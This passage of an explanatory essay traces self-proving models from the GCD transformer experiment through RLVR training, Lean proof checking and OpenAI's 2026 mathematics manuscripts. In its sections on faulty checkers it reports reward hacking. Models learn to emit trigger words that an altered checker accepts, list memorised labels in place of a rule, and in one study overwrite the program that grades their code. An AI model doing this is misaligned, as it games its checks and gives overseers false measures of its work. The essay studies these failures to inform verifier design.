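V also accepts other coefficients, such as 4 and −5 for 212 and 159, since 848 − 795 = 53. Extended Euclid always returns the same pair for the same input, so the training data contained only one proof for each problem. This avoids having to predict which of several valid proofs the honest prover will choose.

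### A month of learning from verdicts

RLVF started from a weaker TL model and raised its verifiability without more transcripts from an honest prover. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the improvement. The starting point is 40% in the text but 48% in a figure, and the final result is 79.3% in the text but 78.3% in the results table. These figures put the gain at about 30 to 39 percentage points.

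The RLVF run of four million iterations took one month and four days on a single graphics processor. That is more than 600 times as long as a run of annotated TL, which reached a much higher verifiability. Amit and colleagues did only one RLVF run, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between runs.

RLVF is meant for problems without an efficient honest prover, but the GCD has one. The experiment still shows that a model able to prove some of its answers can learn to prove more from V's verdicts alone. The setting was also safe for RLVF, because V never accepted a wrong answer that training could then reinforce.

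### Showing the model some of the working

Annotated TL adds the first few steps of extended Euclid to each transcript. For the inputs 46 and 39, the steps are:

| Step | Current number | Its coefficient for 46 | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 39 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Result | 1 | −11 | |

From the third row on, each number equals the number two rows above minus the quotient times the number directly above. For example, the fourth number is 39 − 5 × 7 = 4. The coefficients follow the same rule, so the coefficient in the fourth row is 0 − 5 × 1 = −5. The last row gives the GCD, 1, and the first coefficient, −11. The second coefficient must then be 13, because −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1.

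With a cutoff of three, the model learns to write the GCD, then the first three rows, then −11 and 13. It has to get from the third row to the coefficients without writing the steps in between. Since it writes the GCD before the working, the working can help it find the proof but not the answer. That fits the results, in which annotation raised verifiability by almost 36 percentage points but didn't improve accuracy.

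Annotation also changes what a rejection tells the user. With plain TL, only 12 of the 397 rejected answers were wrong. With annotated TL, V rejected just 40 answers, and 14 of them were wrong, so a rejection is a much stronger reason to check the answer. (The first version of the paper gave the verifiability of annotated TL as 96.7%, as Paradise's slides still do. The difference is within the margin of error.)

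Amit and colleagues tested how many annotated steps the model needs by training models with no annotations and with annotations cut off at three to seven steps, with three runs for each setting. Each step adds three numbers, so seven steps add at least 63 tokens to a transcript that otherwise has at most 12. Verifiability rose with the number of steps despite the longer transcripts.

The models must have learned to do some of the computation internally, beyond the steps of Euclid's algorithm that they write out. A model that could only write out the steps, with a cutoff of three, could prove its answer only for pairs on which the algorithm finishes within three steps, and it would fail on 46 and 39. Amit and colleagues estimated from 100,000 random pairs how often the algorithm finishes within each cutoff, which gives an upper limit on the verifiability of such a model. Every model they trained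 exceeded the limit for its cutoff.

Amit and colleagues describe this as generalising beyond the annotations. However, the training data included pairs that need more steps than the cutoff, along with their final coefficients. The result therefore doesn't show that a model trained only on pairs with short computations could prove answers for pairs with longer ones.

### The choice of base

Charton had found that transformers learn GCDs better when the base has many different prime factors. To see whether the same is true of proofs, Amit and colleagues trained models with 68 bases between 2 and 1,386, divided equally among those with one, two, three and four different prime factors. These runs were shorter, with 20,000 iterations on about a million examples.

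Bases with more prime factors led to higher verifiability. The error bars of the four groups didn't overlap, but the groups differed by only a few percentage points, which Amit and colleagues attribute to the smaller amount of training data. The size of the base may also affect verifiability. A base with four different prime factors has to be at least 210, while a base with only one can be as small as 2. In base 2, the number 10,000 has 14 digits, so the model has to write a much longer proof.

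### A problem the verifier could solve alone

V performs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions. For numbers up to 10,000, Euclid's algorithm never needs more than 18 divisions, and for 212 and 159 it needs only two. V could therefore compute the GCD itself with little more work than checking a proof takes, and sometimes with less. The trained prover is also unnecessary, since a few lines of code for extended Euclid can prove every answer, while the best model proves 96%. Amit and colleagues chose a task that made transcripts easy to produce and results easy to check, but it can't show whether training works when the honest prover has to do far more work than the verifier.

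The proof is also a single message, so the experiment tests whether a model can prove its own answers but not whether it can do so through interaction. V asks no questions, so the model never has to respond to something it couldn't predict, as it would in the coin-tossing test for telling two graphs apart, or stay consistent over many rounds.

The test pairs came from the same distribution as the training pairs, so the results don't show how often the model could prove its answers for larger numbers.

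Another limitation is that each task needs its own model and verifier. For the GCD, the verifier was easy to write because it rests on an identity that Étienne Bézout published in 1779.

### Beyond the GCD

The code, data and trained models are public. Other researchers could repeat all the TL runs in about 40 hours on one graphics processor, but the RLVF run would take another month. In his slides from March 2026, Paradise still used the GCD results to illustrate TL, under the heading "Ancient Experiments". His plans include a single model that can prove its answers to many different verifiers, and models that write proofs in languages based on Lean, a system for checking formal proofs.

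A related experiment suggests that longer proofs will be harder. In *SCOPE* (2026), a language model with 135 million parameters, about 20 times as many as the GCD model, wrote the text of proofs directly. It predicted 96.4% of tokens correctly on held-out examples from its training distribution, but none of its proofs passed in a first test on long chains of reasoning.

If each token had an independent 96.4% chance of being correct, a nine-token transcript like the one for 212 and 159 would be entirely correct about 72% of the time, but a 100-token proof only about 2.5% of the time. In the final version of *SCOPE*, the model plans the steps, and a compiler turns the plan into the proof text that the model used to write.

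## 2024 to 2026: Training large models on a checker's verdict

The model that learned to prove GCDs had 6.3 million parameters. In November 2024, six months after Amit and colleagues first circulated their paper, researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI used automatic checkers to train language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They called the method *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (RLVR) in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024).

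They collected about 30,000 prompts whose responses a program could check. Half were school and competition mathematics problems with stored answers. For these, the program extracted the final answer from the model's response and compared it with the stored one. The other half asked for text that obeys a constraint, such as a minimum number of words.

The model earns a reward of 10 if the checker accepts its response and nothing if it doesn't. Training subtracts from this reward β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. Without such a penalty, a model can get worse at other tasks as it improves at the checked ones. When Lambert and colleagues lowered β, the average score across all their tests usually fell.

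The gains from RLVR were modest at first. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the school problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the competition problems. A later 405-billion-parameter model, trained only on the competition problems, went from 59.9% to 67.3% on them.

RLVR became popular in 2025 through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 showed that rewarding only the final outcome can produce strong reasoning. The model's training algorithm, GRPO, draws several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If the checker accepts two of eight responses, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two accepted responses more likely and the six rejected ones less likely. If it rejects all eight, the model learns nothing from that question. According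 to *DéjàQ* (2026), standard practice by then was to check mathematics against stored answers and code against test suites, often with GRPO as the training algorithm.

### An older idea than its name

In the later version of their paper, Amit and colleagues write that RLVR "implements RLVF by adding KL regularization". Paradise lists several more additions in his slides, such as normalising the rewards, and introduces the topic as "RLVF adoption (sort of)".

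RLVF and RLVR are mathematically similar because both use the policy gradient. RLVF ignores rejected responses, while RLVR usually makes them less likely because it subtracts an average reward from each response's reward. This subtraction mainly reduces the noise in the updates and does not change their average direction.

That doesn't mean RLVR came from RLVF, and Lambert and colleagues don't cite Amit and colleagues. They call RLVR a simplified form of earlier methods, including STaR from 2022, in which a model writes out its reasoning and trains on the attempts that reached the stored answer. They say their contribution was to use an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, apply it beyond mathematics, and make it one stage in training a general-purpose model.

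Training on verdicts was also common elsewhere before 2024. In 2022, Stanislas Polu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write formal proofs by *expert iteration*, in which the model searches for proofs, a proof assistant checks them, and the model trains on the successful ones before searching again. In the same year, Hung Le and colleagues at Salesforce used unit test results to train a model called CodeRL to write programs. Amit and colleagues acknowledge part of this history by describing earlier theorem-proving models as self-proving models for particular proof systems. They added a general definition that requires a sound verifier.

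### A checker that already knows the answer

The GCD verifier needs only the two input numbers, the claimed answer, and two coefficients. A typical RLVR checker for mathematics needs the correct answer, so somebody has to solve every training problem in advance.

A checker that compares a response with a correct stored answer can have a soundness error of zero for the final answer. But a student with a new algebra question has no stored answer, so the checker can't run, and the model hasn't learned to send anything to replace it. The student has a more accurate model but still no proof that this particular answer is right.

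The student may even have fewer warning signs. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects that accompany this kind of training, including that models less often decline to answer and that their stated confidence is a less reliable guide to their accuracy.

Some RLVR checkers do work when the model is in use. Anyone can count the words in a response, and a programmer who has tests can run them on new code, though the tests cover only a few inputs. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the model comes closer to proving its answers. It receives a false mathematical statement and must supply an example that refutes it. For instance, to refute the claim that the order of multiplication never matters in a group, it could name a group and two of its elements, and a program could multiply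 them in both orders.

However, another language model wrote the checking programs, and nobody proved them sound. One author examined 177 of the trained models' outputs, 101 of which the programs had accepted, and traced no error to a faulty program. This implies, with 95% confidence, that faulty programs wrongly accepted no more than about 3% of accepted outputs like these, but it doesn't rule out a fault that a later model might find.

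### Right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted

In slides from March 2026, Paradise concedes that verifiers in RLVR "have rarely been provably sound". Many aren't complete either. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based mathematics checkers seldom accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of right ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. The usual reason is format, as when the stored answer is 0.5 and the model writes 1/2. One checker was also unsound, because it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

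Tests for code can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model's repair counts as correct if it passes the tests for that problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The benchmark's tests are also unsound. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack in which a program kept trying repairs known to be wrong. It found a passing one for 28.5% of the problems sampled.

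Language models used as checkers tend to accept responses they should reject. Some approve a response that consists of a single colon. In one study, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted responses containing only a symbol or a stock opening 80.6% of the time on average.

A model's abilities are also harder to measure when it exploits such faults. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied greatly depending on how METR treated cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

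### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The harm a faulty checker does in training depends on the kind of error. Suppose first that the errors are random, so that the checker accepts each right answer with probability c and each wrong one with probability s, whatever the response looks like. These probabilities are also the expected rewards. GRPO compares responses with one another, so only the difference, c − s, affects what the model learns. In theory, a model trained using a checker with c = 80% and s = 30% learns half as fast as one trained using a perfect checker. If c and s are equal, the verdict contains no information, and if s is larger, training favours wrong answers.

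Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment in the survey, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes c − s only 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But a Llama model's performance collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so the formula doesn't predict every result.

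The result can be very different if a model can cause the checker's error. Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments the survey describes, altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The trained model answered correctly 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. When the trigger was instead "Certainly" at the start of the response, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. The size of the drop depended on how often the model initially wrote the trigger and how much reward it gained from it. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because right answers brought more reward.

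An average error rate can therefore be a poor substitute for soundness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a task that makes the difference easy to calculate. The model receives six digits and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair made up of 1s and 2s, and must write out all six pairs. The checker looks only at the last pair. It never rejects a right answer, and it accepts a random wrong one about a quarter of the time, since there are four possible pairs. But a prover that works out the last pair and makes up the rest always passes, so the soundness error is 100%, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for adopting this strategy.

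A checker can also work correctly but test the wrong claim. In another experiment from the survey, models had to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, and the checker tested only whether the answer gave each example its proper label. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the examples with their labels after training instead of giving a rule. The checker accepted these lists because they reproduced the labels, but they couldn't be used to label new examples.

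Choosing the best of many attempts can expose the same weakness without further training. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a checker picked one program from a pool. With a pool of one, the average true score was 0.079. When the checker ran the programs, the score rose to 0.831 with a pool of 2,048. When the checker was a trained model, the score peaked at a pool of about 512 and then fell to 0.104, even as the checker's ratings kept rising. Retraining the checker on the results of running the programs it rated highest roughly doubled the true score of its later choices, from 0.154 to 0.306.

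Faults in the checker do not always lead to collapse. In one coding study, weak tests raised the training reward by over eight points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, because the model did not learn to produce more of the incorrect programs that passed the tests. Gupta and Joshi also warn that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

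In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) weakened an exact verifier in seven ways and trained models against each weakened version, while the original verifier scored every response. They report that an audit of the weakened verifier, together with a short trial run, predicts what kind of failure training will produce. Outside mathematics and code, developers seldom have an exact verifier to compare with.

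Using a trusted checker occasionally isn't always enough. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using an accurate checker at every tenth step made an otherwise lasting plateau temporary, but preventing collapse required an accurate checker at every second step. Even then, the model kept writing the trigger.

Soundness also assumes that the prover can only send messages, not act on the verifier's machine. In one surveyed study, a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It learned to do so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems properly.

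### New abilities or more reliable old ones

RLVF can start only from a model that already proves some of its answers. Whether it can then improve the model much further depends on whether training on verdicts adds abilities or makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers have disputed this question for RLVR since 2025.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for the second view. Each model got many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but the starting models solved more problems with many attempts. The starting models also already produced the lines of reasoning that the trained models used.

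A simple case shows how both results can hold. Suppose the starting model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts, and the trained model always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the starting model solves about five problems and the trained model 80. With 100 attempts per problem, the starting model solves about 99, and the trained model still solves 80.

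Experiments with meaningless rewards support the same conclusion. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must have been there already. But other model families mostly did not show these gains, and the test may have been in this Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete more than half of the problems word for word, while a Llama model could complete under 4%. Researchers still disagree about what caused the gains.

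The formula that RLVR maximises doesn't settle whether training gives a model new abilities. At the formula's exact optimum, the odds of an accepted response are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(reward/β), and the accepted responses keep their relative proportions, so in that sense RLVR only reweights what the starting model could write. But with the reward of 10 and the β of 0.05 that Lambert and colleagues used for their smallest model, the factor is e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. A response that the starting model would write once in 10²⁰ attempts would become almost certain, and most people would call that a new ability. In practice, training never reaches this optimum, because right answers are too rare at the start. Even a model that is right 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of eight.

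A curriculum, such as one that puts easier problems first, might avoid this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting abilities, so the dispute continues.

If the sceptical view is right, Transcript Learning (TL) would be more important for self-proving models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that a model can gain new patterns of reasoning by imitating a stronger one, and TL trains a model to imitate an honest prover. RLVF would then mainly make the resulting proofs more reliable. Large models are usually trained in a similar order, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes as supervised training on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning on verdicts. The GCD experiment doesn't show which view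 is right, because Amit and colleagues didn't report how many answers the starting model could have proved with repeated attempts.

A sound verifier also changes which model is more useful. In the example with 100 problems, a user who has no verifier needs the trained model, because they can't tell the starting model's one right answer in 20 from the other 19. A user whose verifier has a soundness error of zero could let the starting model try until the verifier accepts, which would take about 20 attempts per problem and would solve some problems that the trained model never solves.

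## 2025 to 2026: Where sound verifiers exist and where they do not

A verifier with a soundness error of zero already exists for much of mathematics. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

A model that writes Lean proofs fits the general definition of a self-proving model. The input is a formal statement, and every valid proof of it is a correct output. Some inputs have no correct output, because the statement is false or because Lean's axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Limiting proof length and checking time keeps the verifier efficient. The model's verifiability is the share of statements drawn from a given distribution that it proves. The proof is a single message, as it is for the greatest common divisor (GCD). But finding a Lean proof can take vastly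 more work than checking it, and the GCD experiment couldn't test that case.

The soundness error is zero only if the kernel has no bugs, the axioms are consistent and the proof avoids certain features of Lean. For example, a user can declare a false statement as an axiom or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 conjectures, lists the few features that can let unsound content through. A verifier has to reject proofs that use them.

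### From olympiad problems to research

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs. A language model translated about a million mathematical problems into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or refute. A wrong translation does little harm in this kind of training, because AlphaProof can still learn from proving the mistranslated statement.

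At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaProof and a separate system for geometry together scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

By 2026, AI companies had moved on to research problems, and not all of their proofs were formal. In February, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without experts. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but experts had found an error in another that it had been confident about. In August, OpenAI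 published ten more results, this time with Lean proofs (Willison, 2026).

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. Lean catches this kind of mistake. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

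About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results, or roughly 4% of the problems posed. This is a crude estimate of the model's verifiability, since several problems may belong to one family and OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

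People have to check those results themselves. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

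A verifier is also no use to people who can't see the proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI was withholding it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

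### When the formal statement is not the intended one

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the formal statement means what its author intended.

Small conventions can change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, and the statement "some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n" is true with n = 0. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so the kernel will accept a proof even though the theorem applies to nothing.

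When a question asks for an answer instead of a proof, somebody has to check that the answer is informative as well as correct. For example, the first problem of the 2024 Olympiad asked for all real numbers with a certain property, and the right answer is the even integers. If a model answered "all the real numbers with that property", Lean would accept a one-line proof that this set equals itself.

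The gap became a practical issue with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the written paper with the Lean code and found that the two often differed. Many results in the code require stronger bounds on derivatives than the corresponding results in the paper.

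Suppose a paper claims a result for every function whose first derivative is bounded, but its Lean code proves the result only for functions whose first three derivatives are bounded. The code is correct, but Lean hasn't checked the paper's broader claim, which may still be true.

Such a difference doesn't necessarily affect the main result. If Lean accepts the whole proof and the final theorem has the intended meaning, that theorem is true, regardless of the intermediate steps in the paper. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times. But the code doesn't verify the paper, which mathematicians read to understand why the theorem is true. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two different proofs.

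Checking a translation can still be much easier than checking a proof. A reader who trusts the kernel has to understand only the final statement and the definitions it uses, which may fill a few pages when the proof fills a thousand. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* automated part of this work. One language model translated each Lean statement back into literal English, with instructions to preserve any mistakes. Another checked the result against the original conjecture for problems such as a missing assumption or a changed conclusion. Nobody has proved a bound on how often this pair of models overlooks a mistake, so the soundness error of zero applies to the proof but not to the translation.

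Sometimes a faithful translation isn't possible yet because Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacks the necessary concepts. In those cases, the study stated the missing facts as explicit assumptions, so the resulting proof is only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Programs that come with proofs

Programmers can use the same approach. They write a *specification*, a formal description of what a program must do, and a model writes the program along with a proof that it meets the specification. Lean, Dafny and Verus (a tool for the programming language Rust) can check such proofs. Unlike unit tests, the proof covers every possible input.

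In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications to test how well existing language models could do this. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures don't measure the languages alone. But Dafny's built-in solver fills in many proof steps, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof. The study also found that success on an easier task, completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

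These results start from a finished specification, and writing one is often the hard part. For example, requiring a sorting program's output to be in ascending order is not enough, because a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For a program that schedules hospital staff or approves loans, few people could list every such requirement, and a verifier can't check the ones they forget.

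Models have trouble with this too. Zhe Ye and colleagues tested them in 2025 on 189 Lean programming tasks described in ordinary language. The best model wrote an adequate specification for only about half of them, and its proofs succeeded less than 5% of the time. Newer models are probably much better at the proofs, judging by OpenAI's results in mathematics. It is harder to measure whether they have improved as much at working out what a user wants.

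Amitayush Thakur and colleagues proposed one way to measure it, also in 2025. The model must write a specification and then prove in Lean that this specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by people. The test is sound, but like the stored answers used to train large models, it works only where someone has already done the task correctly.

### Questions with no formal answer

The theorem IP = PSPACE provides verifiers for a very wide range of problems, but only ones with an exact definition. Other questions first need a formal translation, and many have several possible translations. Someone who asks for "the best route to the airport" may want the fastest, the cheapest or the one least likely to make them miss their flight. A model could prove that a route is the fastest on a given map, but the user would first have to decide that "best" means fastest.

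The meaning of an empirical claim may be clear, but the evidence for it isn't in the input. If the claim is that a drug lowers blood pressure by ten points on average, a verifier can check the arithmetic on the records of 500 patients. With fresh samples, it can also check whether the average holds for the population they come from. But it can't tell from the records whether a clinic invented them, and if the patients weren't assigned to the drug at random, the drop may have another cause. A forecast of tomorrow's weather has a right answer, but no verifier can check it today.

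People may disagree about matters of judgment, such as whether an essay is persuasive, even when they have all the evidence. One approach is to *define* the right answer as whatever a particular person would decide. Zhang and colleagues describe protocols of this kind by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) and others, in which a task is a long computation that occasionally relies on a person's judgment. In Brown-Cohen's version, two models debate the result, and an efficient verifier needs only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim. The guarantee is relative to that person's judgment, even if it is poor.

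### When a person does the checking

Zhang and colleagues study a different role for people, that of a reviewer who makes mistakes. Their model covers only claims that are objectively true or false. The reviewer has a limited number of rounds and accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks.

In one example, an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts picks requirements at random and compares them with records of speakers and rooms.

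Suppose there are 50 requirements, a bad schedule breaks at least ten of them, and the organiser makes a slip in 1% of checks. If every slip gives the wrong verdict on the schedule, 14 random checks are enough to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. A correct schedule passes all 14 about 87% of the time. But if a bad schedule might break only one requirement, keeping that chance below 5% takes 150 checks, and a correct schedule passes them all only 22% of the time. The organiser would do better to check all 50 requirements once. Random checks save work only when errors are widespread or when the proof system spreads them out, as sum-check and Kilian's proofs do.

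A further risk in conversation is that the model's answers can influence what the reviewer looks at next. Zhang and colleagues allow follow-up questions as long as each round has a fixed probability of using a random check instead. If that probability is one half, the example needs 29 checks instead of 14.

They haven't tested the theory on people. In their simulations, a second language model played the reviewer on two sets of difficult exam questions. The answers the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the prover was told to defend wrong answers, the reviewer rejected most of them. The guarantee requires knowing how often people make mistakes, which these simulations can't measure.

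### Where labels can replace a definition

Nobody can write a formal definition of what a tumour looks like on an X-ray, but doctors can label examples. PAC verification needs only labelled examples, so it can apply where no verifier for individual answers exists. But it guarantees only a low average loss relative to the best rule in a class.

The verifier's examples have to come from the distribution that matters to the user. A hospital can draw them from its own patients, but it shouldn't accept them from the company selling the model, which could choose easy cases. For a general-purpose language model, the distribution is unclear because users ask different questions and the questions change over time. Many of them also have no single correct label.

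The known protocols are also narrow. Those by Goldwasser, Mutreja, Shafer, Gur and their colleagues that have efficient honest provers cover classes such as unions of intervals, functions with few Fourier coefficients, juntas and certain shallow circuits, none of which describes the neural networks people use. Several require uniformly random inputs, and a uniformly random black-and-white image is noise. The papers prove theorems and don't report running the protocols on real data.

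Gur and colleagues' protocol for provers with unlimited computing power covers neural networks, since a network's finitely many possible weight settings define a finite class of models. But the GCD transformer has 6.3 million 32-bit weights, so the number of settings the prover would have to compare has about 60 million digits.

A more modest goal is to verify that a network is about as good as a particular training algorithm would make it. Each step of gradient descent needs one average over the data for every weight. A prover could supply these averages, and the verifier could check them afterwards on fresh examples, as in the protocols for statistical algorithms. The GCD transformer's 100,000 training steps involve about 630 billion averages. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 154,000 examples are enough to check all of them to within 1% of their range, with 95% confidence.

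The obstacle is computing time. The verifier would have to calculate the gradient on all 154,000 examples at every step, while training used only 1,024 examples per step. Checking would therefore take about 150 times as much computing as training. An error of 1% could also be larger than many of the averages, and reducing it to 0.1% would take 100 times as many examples. A useful protocol for neural networks would have to save the verifier computing time as well as data.

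### One model for many verifiers

Amit and colleagues' methods require a separate model for each verifier V. Paradise hopes instead to train a single model that would work for every V in some class. The model would receive V and the question x as input, then produce an answer and prove it to V.

The class of verifiers has to be restricted. A model that could prove every provable answer to every efficient verifier could solve all NP-complete problems, which most theorists believe no efficient algorithm can do. Within a suitable class, a user could write a new verifier and use it immediately, without training another model.

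The user would also have to be sure that the new verifier is sound. Soundness already has to hold against provers that know V's code, so giving the model the code doesn't weaken a sound verifier. But if V has a bug, a model that can read the code is well placed to exploit it. Paradise plans to study a related question, which is what happens when training uses verifiers that are sound only on average. He says this notion could be useful, but also that models may learn to hack the verifier.

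Lean partly removes the need for a separate verifier for each task. One kernel can check proofs about prime numbers, sorting programs and fluid equations, because the task is part of the formal statement. A single model trained on the results of Lean's proof checks can therefore handle many tasks, as long as someone states each one correctly. Paradise is working with Thomas Bourgeat on specialised languages based on Lean, which could make statements and proofs in a particular field easier to write.

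The format of the proofs matters because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Gozon and Tian point out that even if users' questions look like ordinary text, the proofs may look unlike anything the model was trained on. This is less of a problem with Lean code, because mathematicians have published a lot of it that models can learn from.

Developers could help fill the gap by building training data backwards from solutions. Because such data can be biased, Amit and colleagues recommend using varied generators and testing models on inputs from other sources.
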